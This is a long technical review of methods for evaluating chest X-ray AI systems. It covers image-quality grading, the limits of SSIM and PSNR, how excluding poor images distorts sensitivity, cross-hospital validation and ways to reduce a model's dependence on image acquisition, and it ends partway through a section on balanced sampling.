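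Software can apply the same rule to every image by measuring the anatomy. In *Semantic Landmark Detection in Chest Radiographs*, Seibold, Havemann and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find named points on the bones and organs. They used the points to assess inspiration by counting the ribs above the diaphragm, and rotation by comparing the distances from each collarbone to the midline. They checked these measurements against comments in MIMIC-CXR reports. The AUC for poor inspiration was 0.88 on PA images and 0.86 on AP images, but for rotation it was only 0.76 and 0.74. Small errors in placing the points may matter more for rotation because the distances are short. Radiologists may also mention rotation only when it interferes with their reading, so some of the apparent errors may be rotated images whose reports don't mention it.

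Other grading models are trained on example images. *Radiologist-Trained AI Model for Identifying Suboptimal Chest-Radiographs* (2023) tested five such classifiers, one for each type of defect, on 1,076 images from five sites.

| Defect | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing anatomy | 78% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Anatomy hidden by the chin, arms or objects | 91% | 97% | 0.94 |
| Wrong exposure | 90% | 93% | 0.91 |
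| Shallow breath | 96% | 92% | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 92% | 96% | 0.94 |

A single chest radiologist supplied the labels, so the table shows how well the classifiers reproduced that person's judgement. About two-thirds of the test images were suboptimal, because the researchers found them by searching radiology reports. Flags would be less reliable in ordinary use. If one image in twenty had missing anatomy, then in every 1,000 images the first classifier would flag 39 of the 50 incomplete ones and about 48 complete ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

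Liu, Carrion and Badawy (2025), in *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs*, used radiographers' decisions as labels instead. They trained two neural networks on 4,000 rejected and 4,000 accepted images from an Australian health network and report AUCs of 0.97 and 0.95. But the test set had only 50 images, hand-picked by two radiographers. The better network correctly classified 24 of the 25 rejected images and 20 of the 25 accepted ones (80%, with a 95% interval of 61% to 91%).

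The labels are a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals accept lower-quality images of inpatients in critical condition. Two equally blurred images could therefore have opposite labels if one patient was in intensive care and the other had walked in. A network trained on such labels could learn to recognise the kind of patient as well as the blur. The three radiologists who graded the test images also varied in their answers, partly because they did not know why each patient needed the X-ray.

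*Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose AI model that accepts images and text to grade the images in MIMIC-CXR. The model received the European quality criteria, the deviation index and four numerical quality scores, and graded 32,826 images as mildly suboptimal and 22,840 as severely suboptimal.

To check the grades, Zhu and colleagues found 100 cases in which a radiographer had retaken an image within 30 minutes in the same projection. They report that the grader was consistent with the radiographer in 99% of these cases, but they counted a case as consistent if the first image's grade was lower than or equal to the retake's. A grader that gave every image the same grade would therefore score 100%. The useful figure would be how often the first image got a strictly lower grade.

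A quality grade is most useful to an evaluator if it predicts where a diagnostic system will fail. Zhu and colleagues tested R2GenGPT, a program that writes radiology reports, on images of each grade. They describe a steady decline in performance, and the wording of the program's reports did match the radiologists' less closely on suboptimal images. But its F1 score for findings was 0.275 on standard images, 0.291 on mildly suboptimal ones and 0.275 on severely suboptimal ones. F1 tends to rise when findings are more common, so sicker patients in the suboptimal groups may have hidden a real decline. The standard images also came from stationary machines, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of image quality from that of machine type.

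### SSIM, PSNR and other numerical measures

Engineers who compress images or remove noise from them often judge the result with a formula that compares the altered image with the original. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between matching pixels. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses it in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an 8-bit image. A higher PSNR means a smaller average difference.

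SSIM (structural similarity index) compares small windows of the two images, often 11 pixels wide. For each pair of matching windows,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright or dark in both. The small constants c and d prevent division by numbers close to zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

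Both measures average over the whole image, so a small change that matters can barely affect them. Suppose software erases a 6 mm nodule from a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image, and the nodule covers about 160 pixels and is 20 grey levels brighter than the lung around it. The MSE is 160 × 20² / 1,024², or 0.06, which gives a PSNR of about 60 decibels. Only about 600 of the roughly one million windows touch the nodule, so the average SSIM would stay above 0.999 even if SSIM fell to 0 in all 600. Brightening every pixel of the original by 10 grey levels keeps the nodule but gives a PSNR of only 28 decibels, so PSNR would rank the image without the nodule far above the one that shows it.

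*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures with expert opinion in a dataset called XQA-Chest. The researchers took 323 frontal images from Cambridge University Hospitals, processed with the settings that clinicians there preferred, and changed display settings such as contrast and sharpness to make 1,571 altered versions. Five radiologists and reporting radiographers rated how usable each version was for diagnosis on a four-point scale. The researchers adjusted for how strict each rater was and averaged the ratings.

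The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the average rating. A value of 1 means that both rank the images identically, and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Needs the original image | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| HaarPSI | Yes | 0.87 |
| GMSD | Yes | 0.86 |
| SSIM at several scales | Yes | 0.84 |
| SSIM | Yes | 0.78 |
| Root of the MSE | Yes | 0.66 |
| PAQ2PIQ | No | 0.61 |
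| PSNR | Yes | 0.52 |
| NIQE | No | 0.41 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | No | 0.21 |

HaarPSI and GMSD, which compare edges and local detail, came closest to the experts. SSIM did better than the abstract suggests when it groups SSIM with PSNR as measures that often fail to match expert judgement. SSIM's correlation with the average of the five experts' ratings was 0.78, while correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.34 to 0.74. However, an average of five ratings is steadier than one person's ratings, so it is easier to match.

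With a fixed peak value (MAX), PSNR depends only on the MSE, so PSNR and the root of the MSE should rank the images identically and have equally strong correlations. They didn't, which suggests that the peak value or the grey scale varied between images. Anyone who publishes a PSNR should state the peak value.

These correlations apply to changes in display settings, which can't reproduce the effects of a shallow breath or a lung top cut out of the image. The five best measures also need a good original for comparison, which doesn't exist for a patient whose only X-ray is bad. Even when there is an original, the formulas treat it as perfect, so an exact copy of an image that cuts off the top of a lung has an SSIM of 1. Measures that need no original could grade hospital images, but the best of the four that Fytas and colleagues tried reached a correlation of only 0.61. Zhu and colleagues'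 grader uses a version of NIQE, which did worse.

### What exclusion does to sensitivity

The numbers in this example are invented. A test set has 1,000 images with disease, of which 900 are adequate and 100 are poor. The AI system finds the disease in 90% of the adequate images (810) and 60% of the poor ones (60).

| Treatment of the poor images | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers exclude them | 810 of 900 | 90% |
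| The system reads them | 870 of 1,000 | 87% |
| The system rejects them, and they count as missed | 810 of 1,000 | 81% |

All three figures are correct, but each applies to a different way of using the system. A hospital that will run the system on every image should expect 87%. If the system rejects poor images and a radiologist reads them promptly, 90% fairly describes the system's performance on the images it reads, while accuracy on the rejected images depends on the radiologist. If nobody follows up the rejected images, the hospital will find only 81% of the patients with disease.

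The gap widens where poor images are common. If half of the images with disease were poor, as might happen in an intensive care unit, sensitivity would still be 90% after excluding them, but 75% on all images and 45% if the excluded images counted as missed cases.

Exclusion can distort specificity in the same way. A rejected image from a healthy patient is neither a false alarm nor a correct all-clear, and the patient may need another X-ray. Two systems that reject different images are also hard to compare, because the one that rejects more of the difficult images is tested on easier ones. An evaluator should compare them on the images that both accepted and then on the full set.

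### Strict criteria in a Thai study

In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026) describe the development at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok of Inspectra CXR, a system that detects nine conditions. They used only digital PA images of adults with full lung coverage and adequate penetration, positioning and contrast. They excluded portable, rotated and angled images, and any with blur, motion, wrong exposure or damaged file records. They also removed duplicates when a patient had more than one examination on the same day. Software checked the file records and then the images, which left 874,858 images.

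The system had an average AUC of 0.994 on 19,871 of these images, which the developers had held back for testing. This result applies to well-taken PA images and can't show how the system would handle the kinds of image the criteria removed.

The criteria probably also changed the mix of diseases in the dataset. Only 472 of the 874,858 images show a pneumothorax, or about one in 1,850, compared with about one in 21 in ChestX-ray14. Routine checks of healthy people may explain some of this difference. But patients with a pneumothorax often have portable images, sometimes several in one day as doctors check a chest tube, so the criteria would have excluded many of these images.

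If the product will read only images like these, the manufacturer should state the same limits in the instructions, and the hospital needs a reliable way to keep other images out.

### Lateral images in a frontal-only system

A filter can fail without anyone noticing at the time. In *AI-Based CXR First Reading* (2023), Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial system that reads only frontal images, on 5,373 examinations from hospitals and clinics in Moscow. The software selected images by their DICOM tags, but some tags were wrong because of human error, so it analysed lateral images as if they were frontal.

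After the system had analysed the examinations, Vasilev and colleagues excluded 621 (12%) because of lateral views, rotated patients or images of other body parts. They give one total for all these reasons, so readers can't tell how often the tags failed. A hospital using the system would have received results for the excluded examinations too.

The system had an AUC of 0.84 and a sensitivity of 77% on the remaining 4,752 examinations, finding about 534 of the 694 abnormal cases. If the excluded examinations were abnormal at the same rate, they included about 91 more abnormal cases. Counting all of those as missed would lower the sensitivity to 68%. This assumption is pessimistic, but it shows how much the result could depend on the exclusions.

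The same system had an AUC of 0.94 on a curated set of 73 cases that excluded technical defects, medical devices and cases on which experts disagreed. Its AUC was 0.84 on the larger test, but poor images can't explain the whole difference, because Vasilev and colleagues excluded many of them from that test too. They attribute the lower accuracy mainly to findings that experts considered unimportant, and to missed opacities, nodules and calcifications.

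The published examples also suggest that the rule on rotation was unclear. One excluded image shows a rotated patient in whom a radiologist had reported an opacity in the right lung. An image of another rotated patient stayed in the study, and the system wrongly reported a nodule and a widened centre of the chest. A written limit on rotation would have made such decisions easier to check.

Vasilev and colleagues recommend that AI systems check the image itself instead of trusting the tags. This should be feasible for lateral views, since VinDr-CXR used a classifier to help remove them.

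### Poor images and very ill patients

There are good reasons to reject some images. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) describes a commercial tool that reported an effusion, consolidation and atelectasis on an underexposed image of a patient without disease. Another patient's first image cut off the bottom of the lungs, and the tool found nothing. It flagged a nodule on a second image of the lung bases, and a CT scan ten months later led to a diagnosis of lung cancer. Two individual cases can't show how often such errors occur, but for the second patient, a warning that part of the lung was missing would have been safer than a report of no abnormality.

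The objection to excluding the poorest images is that they often come from the sickest patients. In Zhu and colleagues' grading of MIMIC-CXR, 63% of the severely suboptimal images showed tubes or other devices, compared with 51% of the mildly suboptimal ones. Effusion was also more common (35% against 29%), and fewer had no finding (11% against 14%). Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that their grader works, since very ill patients are hard to position. The grader may also have marked images down because of the tubes and fluid. Either way, excluding the severely suboptimal images would remove a group with more disease.

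Rejecting an image helps the patient only if someone retakes it or reads it anyway. Dasegowda and colleagues point out that a radiographer often can't get a better image of a patient on life support. Repeating the X-ray would add radiation and delay without improving the picture. For these patients, it is probably better to show the AI result with a specific warning, such as "lung bases not visible", and send the image to a radiologist. Evaluators should test how accurate the AI is on images that trigger the warning.

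### Reporting exclusions

Researchers should write the exclusion rules before they run the AI system, with measurable limits where possible. A rule such as "exclude if the top of either lung is missing" lets another reader make the same decision, whereas "poor quality" is too vague. Whoever grades the images should not see the system's output. Software can help when there are many images to check. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free tool, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries, that selects images for an expert to review or exclude.

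Researchers should report how many images they excluded for each reason, separately for AP and PA images and for patients with and without the disease. If a filter rejects 4% of images from healthy patients but 15% from patients with effusions, it may be misclassifying fluid as poor exposure. Researchers should also report sensitivity and specificity with and without the excluded images. If the system gave no answer for some of these images, they can calculate sensitivity twice, counting the unanswered images with disease first as missed and then as detected, to show the range of possible values.

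Another approach is to keep the poor images and report them as a separate group. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, radiologists gave each of 183 portable AP images one point each for adequate exposure, adequate inspiration, no marked angulation and no marked rotation. They called images with three or four points good and the rest poor, and the researchers repeated their analysis within each group. With so few images, the results for each group will be imprecise. But a hospital can weight the two results by its own share of poor images, which it couldn't do if the researchers had excluded those images.

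## Testing on images from other hospitals

An external test uses images from hospitals that supplied no training data. It can show that a system fails elsewhere but not why, because the patients, machines, file processing and labelling may all differ at once.

### Setting up the test

The evaluator first freezes the model, the code that prepares the images and the threshold for each finding. Choosing thresholds on the external images would hide a failure that a hospital might see when it first uses the system. If the hospital plans to adjust the thresholds, the evaluator can first report results with the original ones, then set new thresholds on one group of local patients and test them on another.

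Each finding should mean the same thing at both sites, and matching the labels takes judgement. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) counted "lung lesion" in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and "mass" or "nodule" in ChestX-ray14, as lung cancer. They did this on a radiologist's advice, although many nodules are harmless. They left out "infiltration" because it was too vague to match.

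Graded labels also need a cut-off. *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a German bedside dataset with findings graded from 0 to 4. It counted grades 0 and 1 as absent and grades 2 and 4 as present, and dropped grade 3 as equivocal. A different cut-off would change how common a finding is and how hard it is to see, so researchers should publish the rules they use to convert grades.

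The evaluator also needs a side-by-side record of the test sets. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) give a good example in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* For each site, they list the source of the labels, the projections, the patients' age and sex, and the number of images with each finding. The record shows that PA images made up 62% of their ChestX-ray14 test set and all of their VinDr-CXR set. They knew the projection of only 202 of their 720 CheXpert images, and 16% of those were PA. A fuller record would add the machines and exposure settings. Where these details are available, the evaluator should report results for each projection and machine, with the number of images behind each figure.

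### AUPRC and F1

Many external tests report two measures that depend on how common a finding is. Both use precision, the share of flags that are correct. F1 combines precision with sensitivity at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

The F1 score is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of false alarms, misses and twice the correct flags. The radiologist who read the pig X-rays made 12 correct flags, 3 false alarms and 6 misses, so the F1 score was 24/33, or 0.73.

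AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against sensitivity as the threshold changes. A common way to calculate it is to rank the images from highest to lowest score and average the precision at each image that has the finding. If images with the finding score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and images without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the AUPRC is 0.81. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of images with the finding, rather than a fixed 0.5.

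Both measures can fall when fewer images have the finding, even if the system works as well as before. At a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, F1 is 0.79 if 30% of images have the finding, but 0.32 if 3% do.

### PA images from four datasets

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven common image networks on each of four public datasets and tested every trained network on all four. They used only PA images, and six labels: pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, lung cancer, pleural effusion and no finding. After they reduced the imbalance between labels, each dataset held between 14,180 and 35,892 images. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on validation images from the training dataset, then left them unchanged.

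The table gives the median AUC of the seven networks, with the range in brackets. For each training dataset, it includes the internal test and the external datasets with the highest and lowest median AUC.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.82 (0.74–0.85) | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.63 (0.56–0.70) | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | 0.55 (0.48–0.61) | 0.18 | 0.34 |
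| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 0.87 (0.76–0.89) | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | 0.70 (0.49–0.86) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | 0.50 (0.48–0.74) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| ChestX-ray14 | ChestX-ray14 | 0.91 (0.87–0.92) | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ChestX-ray14 | PadChest | 0.87 (0.72–0.90) | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | 0.52 (0.48–0.54) | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| PadChest | PadChest | 0.94 (0.92–0.94) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
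| PadChest | ChestX-ray14 | 0.81 (0.81–0.83) | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | 0.54 (0.48–0.68) | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The median AUC fell in all twelve external pairings. Every image was PA, so a change in the mix of projections can't have caused the fall, but the datasets still differed in many other ways. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which dataset each of these images came from, and it reached an F1 of 0.993. This doesn't show that the diagnostic networks used the same cues.

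Several external results are no better than chance. Each label applies to one image in six on average, so guessing would give an average AUPRC of about 0.17. Flagging every image for every label would give an F1 of 0.22 to 0.28, depending on the dataset, and the frozen thresholds came close to doing that. ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1% on MIMIC-CXR. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its table has them in the order that fits the other results.)

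The fall in F1 is probably exaggerated, because some of the internal scores look too high. ResNet50 has an internal F1 of 0.85 on CheXpert, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 79%. For a finding present in one image in six, those rates would give an F1 of only 0.58. The averages also give rare findings a lot of weight. Pneumothorax counts for a sixth of each PadChest score, but only 48 of the PadChest images show it, so the test set probably had about five such images.

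Wrong labels could explain part of the drop in performance on images from other hospitals. Two radiologists each checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images per label. They agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. Agreement never exceeded 45% for pneumonia, or 40% for pneumothorax and lung cancer. The written reports agreed with the radiologists on 61 of the 71 disputed MIMIC-CXR images and 64 of the 70 from CheXpert, so the labelling software probably made most of the errors.

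These percentages give all six labels equal weight. Weighting the labels by how often each occurs in the study's images raises agreement to about 70% for MIMIC-CXR and 56% for CheXpert.

### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

Chapagai and colleagues also trained networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on CheXpert. The average AUC of their DenseNet-121 over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, whereas Rafferty and Rajan's seven networks scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on the same pair of datasets.

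The two tests used different findings, and Chapagai and colleagues used labels agreed by panels of three or five radiologists. Better labels are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If half of the positive labels were wrong, and the mislabelled images looked like any others without the finding, a network with a true AUC of 0.82 would score 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.66, still well above 0.54.

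In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) also found that detection of cardiomegaly and effusion transferred well between these public datasets, most of which have software-generated labels. Rafferty and Rajan's near-chance results are therefore unusual. A mistake in preparing the images or matching labels to them could produce such results, and anyone citing these drops as typical should rule that out first.

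An external AUC can be higher than the internal one. The DenseNet's average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 on the internal test to 0.893 on VinDr-CXR. Chapagai and colleagues suggest it rose because a panel of radiologists labelled VinDr-CXR, whereas software extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from reports. The VinDr-CXR images are also all PA, which may have made the test easier.

The thresholds transferred much less well than the AUCs. On CheXpert, the DenseNet's sensitivity for edema fell from 42% to 0.8%, or about one of the 121 cases, although its AUC for edema was still 0.83. Sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 41% to 14%.

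If all the scores fell by a similar amount at the new hospital, sensitivity would drop but AUC would not, because AUC depends on the order of the scores, which would stay the same. A change in how common edema is would not have this effect.

The larger share of AP images is also an unlikely explanation, since Pereira and colleagues' network was more sensitive to edema on AP images. The equalisation of the CheXpert JPEGs could have shifted the scores, but Chapagai and colleagues didn't test this by processing the same images in two ways. Not every score fell, as another network in the study had a sensitivity to atelectasis that rose from 50% to 70% on CheXpert.

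### Ten models in six countries

Xu and colleagues posted their benchmark in May 2025 with eight models and later expanded it to ten. They tested the published models, without further training, on 466,135 images from seven public datasets and five private collections in the United States, Spain, Vietnam, Japan, China and Germany. Their main measure was specificity at 95% sensitivity, which is the share of images without a finding that a hospital could set aside if it accepted missing one case in twenty.

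The best models, MAVL and MedKLIP, reached only 37%. At that threshold, about four in five of their flags were wrong. Both models were trained on X-rays and their written reports, along with medical descriptions of each disease.

MedKLIP's specificity fell the least between the public datasets and the private images, dropping 9 points to about 33%. MAVL fell by 13 points and DenseNet by 15. DenseNet had trained on several of the public datasets, so its public result was partly a test on familiar data. Familiarity may also explain why ResNet came first on the Spanish images, at 48%, since they came from PadChest, which was part of ResNet's training data.

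The size of the gap also depends on which findings the researchers compare. In the first version of the study, MAVL had a higher average AUC on private images (0.95) than on public ones (0.82), but the private average covered only four findings, while the public average covered 24.

Xu and colleagues set a new threshold for every dataset and finding, so the benchmark can't test whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another. It also can't isolate the effect of projection or file format. They pooled AP and PA images, and one private collection consists entirely of bedside images. Five of the seven public datasets are JPEG or PNG files, while at least three of the private collections are DICOM, so format and hospital changed together.

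Average specificity across nine models was 15% for small findings, such as nodules and fractures, and 34% for findings that spread over a large area, such as edema. Low resolution could contribute to this difference, but small findings are harder to see at any resolution.

### Separating the causes of a drop

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes changes in the population, the labelling, the prevalence of disease, the way a disease appears in the body, and the way images are acquired. For chest X-rays, it helps to divide acquisition further into machine, processing and image quality. Each possible cause of a difference in performance between hospitals needs its own comparison.

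| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | Resample one test set to match the other's share of images with the finding |
| Patient mix | Compare patients of similar age and severity, in the same projection |
| Labelling | Have the same readers relabel images from both hospitals |
| Processing | Process the same raw files in both hospitals' ways |
| Machine | Compare machines within one hospital, in similar patients |
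| Image quality | Compare good and poor images of the same patient |

Prevalence is the easiest to check. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines a pure change in prevalence as one in which images with the disease and images without it each look the same as before. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC should then stay the same apart from chance variation, while precision, F1 and AUPRC change. If the AUC clearly falls, something else has changed too.

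When only prevalence has changed, a simple correction can update a model's probabilities, expressed as odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease in training).

If 10% of the training images and 30% of the new hospital's images show the disease, the correction multiplies the odds of disease by about 3.9 and raises a predicted probability of 50% to 79%. If the scores had risen because the images were brighter, the correction would make the error worse by raising them further.

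*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell these situations apart without labels from the new hospital. The method compares the new images with a reference set, using the diagnostic model's scores and a second network's general description of each image. If it detects a difference, it estimates disease prevalence at the new hospital from the scores and resamples the reference set to match. If the image descriptions still differ, more than prevalence has changed.

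Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on PadChest by changing the mix of its two makes of scanner or the share of women. Tests using only the diagnostic model's scores detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women, so steady scores don't prove that the patients or images are the same. The method also puts changes of scanner and changes of patients in the same category, so telling them apart still requires acquisition records.

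A model's performance can depend heavily on the mix of patients. In the first version of Xu and colleagues' study, MAVL's AUC for pneumonia was 0.95 in adults and 0.81 in children. All the models in that version had been trained only on images of adults.

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) compared X-rays taken on two manufacturers' machines at one large Brazilian hospital. Guo, Lu and colleagues trained a separate cardiomegaly classifier on each manufacturer's images and tested each one on both sets, repeating this with ten random splits of the patients.

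| Trained on | AUC on manufacturer 3 | AUC on manufacturer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer 3 | 0.898 | 0.880 |
| Manufacturer 5 | 0.801 | 0.917 |

Within each column, the test images come from the same source. Models trained on the other manufacturer's images scored 0.097 lower on manufacturer 3's images and 0.037 lower on manufacturer 5's. The second difference is smaller than the typical variation between splits. Testing within one hospital removes many differences, but Guo and colleagues didn't match the patients or projections. If one manufacturer made the hospital's portable machines, part of the gap could come from projection or illness.

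Cohen and colleagues argue that poor transfer between public datasets is due more to labels than to images. Models transferred well for cardiomegaly, edema and effusion, but often didn't for infiltration and pneumonia. The researchers reason that a general change in image appearance should have affected most findings. This argument is weak because some changes, such as lower resolution, affect certain findings much more than others.

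Their comparison of labels for the same images is more convincing. Other groups had relabelled some ChestX-ray14 images, and for pneumonia the F1 between the old and new labels was as low as 0.10. Those differences came entirely from the labelling. A model trained on one set of labels would appear to fail when tested against the other.

### How much could image quality explain?

A drop in performance on images from other hospitals is weak evidence that poor images make AI systems fail. Rafferty and Rajan, Xu and colleagues, and Chapagai and colleagues didn't grade their images for inspiration, rotation, coverage or noise, so they can't say how much of a drop came from image quality. Xu and colleagues mention image quality only as one of several possible reasons for the performance gap between public and private images.

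Rafferty and Rajan attribute some of the disagreements between their two radiologists to poor image quality. In 40 of the 47 images the radiologists disagreed on, one accepted the label while the other saw no abnormality or couldn't make out the disease. Poor images could cause this, but so could faint disease on a good image.

An evaluator could estimate how much of a drop in sensitivity between two hospitals is due to image quality by grading the images at both in the same way. Suppose a system's sensitivity at the first hospital is 90% on good images and 70% on poor ones, and 10% of the images with disease are poor. Its overall sensitivity there is 88%. If 40% of the images with disease at the second hospital are poor, and sensitivity for each grade stays the same, the expected overall sensitivity is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70%, or 82%. If the measured sensitivity is 72%, the larger share of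 poor images accounts for at most 6 of the 16 points lost. Those 6 points may partly reflect sicker patients, so repeat images of the same patient would be better evidence.

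## Reducing a model's dependence on image acquisition

A developer can make a model less dependent on image acquisition by changing the images, the training or the decision threshold. A hospital that buys a finished system can usually change only the threshold, and some products don't allow that either.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preprocessing | Original files, and the same code at every hospital | Leaves differences in anatomy and texture | Process the same files in each hospital's way and count the answers that change |
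| Lung cropping or masking | Software that outlines the lungs | Loses findings outside the outline | Compare accuracy at other hospitals with and without it, and inspect the outlines on poor images |
| Augmentation | Only the training images | Longer training and some loss of accuracy | Train a new classifier to find the projection in the model's features for unaltered images |
| Balanced sampling | Correct projection labels, and images of every combination | Discards common images or repeats rare ones | Compare the AUC within each projection before and after |
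| Lesion-level annotation | Radiologists to mark each lesion | Many hours of expert work | Test at other hospitals, and check that the model's boxes contain the lesion |
| One threshold per projection | The projection of each new image, and labelled local images of both kinds | Trades one kind of error for another | Measure sensitivity and specificity for each projection in new patients |

### Preprocessing, cropping and masking

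Many studies of these remedies measure how well a model recognises a patient's race, which radiologists can't do from a chest X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), networks could do it with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, even among patients of similar body-mass index. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that image acquisition and processing affect these predictions, partly because of biases in the clinical datasets. Race recognition is therefore a rough sign of how much a model detects besides the disease, though it doesn't directly measure dependence on projection.

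Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, compared three methods with a baseline that used none of them:

- Masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. The margin was 60 pixels in a 1,024-pixel image, or about 2.5 cm on a 43 cm detector.
- Cropping cuts the image down to a rectangle that contains both lungs.
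- CLAHE (contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation) equalises small tiles of the image separately, limits how far it stretches the contrast in each one, and blends the tiles together.

For each method, a DenseNet-121 was trained on 34,400 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR, one per patient, to detect 11 labels. The network was then frozen, and a race classifier was trained on its features. The internal test used 1,430 MIMIC-CXR images, and the external test used 51,627 from CheXpert. The table shows the average AUC over five training runs.

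| Method | Race, internal | Race, external | Diagnosis, internal | Diagnosis, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered the external AUC for race by 0.030 and the external AUC for diagnosis by only 0.004. But cropping didn't lower the AUC for race on the internal test, so the network's features still held information about race. The race classifier learned from MIMIC-CXR images, and after cropping it may have transferred less well to CheXpert. Training a new race classifier on the CheXpert features would show whether cropping had removed any of that information.

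Masking lowered the external AUC for diagnosis by 0.046. Sutariya and Petersen suggest that masking removes information and creates artificial edges. Alternatively, the baseline may have used a shortcut that works in both datasets, such as projection, and masking may have hidden some of it. Separate AUCs for AP and PA images would help distinguish these explanations.

CLAHE may have had no effect because the JPEG versions of both datasets are already equalised, so this result is weak evidence of its effect on the original DICOM files.

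The researchers also kept only images whose software-drawn lung outlines had a high estimated quality. A lung full of fluid is hard to outline, so cropping and masking could work worse on very ill patients than these results suggest. Cropping also can't hide an image's source, since Dack and Dai's network still identified which dataset an image came from almost perfectly using the lungs, heart and nearby vessels.

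### Augmentation

Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images, so that the model can't rely on cues that vary from copy to copy. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried it on 194,359 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR. They rotated the images by up to 90 degrees in either direction, slanted them by up to 45 degrees, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and warped them as a fisheye lens would.

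The AUC for recognising Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, and for Asian patients from 0.937 to 0.712. Recognition of sex hardly changed (0.992 to 0.986). The average AUC for radiological findings fell modestly, from 0.744 to 0.724. Wang and colleagues distorted both the training and the test images in the race and sex experiment, so some of the fall comes from a harder test. In a second, more relevant experiment, they trained networks to detect disease, then looked for information about race, age and sex in the features, and found less of it after augmentation.

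The effect on fairness was small. Differences in error rate fell from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points between racial groups, from 20.8 to 17.9 between age groups and from 2.7 to 2.1 between the sexes, which the abstract reports as reductions of 5%, 14% and 22%. The intervals before and after overlap almost completely. The gap in AUC between age groups grew slightly.

Wang and colleagues also tried augmentation on an already trained model by averaging its scores over 12 distorted copies of each test image. This reduced the racial gap in error rate to 4.7 points but increased the gap in precision from 4.4 to 6.0 points.

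All four distortions change shapes, whereas differences between machines mostly affect brightness, contrast, noise and sharpness. A developer worried about acquisition should vary those properties too, although Dack and Dai found that random changes in brightness and texture barely reduced a network's ability to name the dataset. The alterations must also preserve the signs of disease. A fisheye distortion can widen the heart relative to the chest, and a model needs to measure that relative width to detect an enlarged heart.

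### Balanced sampling

Balancing breaks the link between projection and diagnosis in the training data. One way is to give each image the weight

share with its label × share with its projection / share with both.

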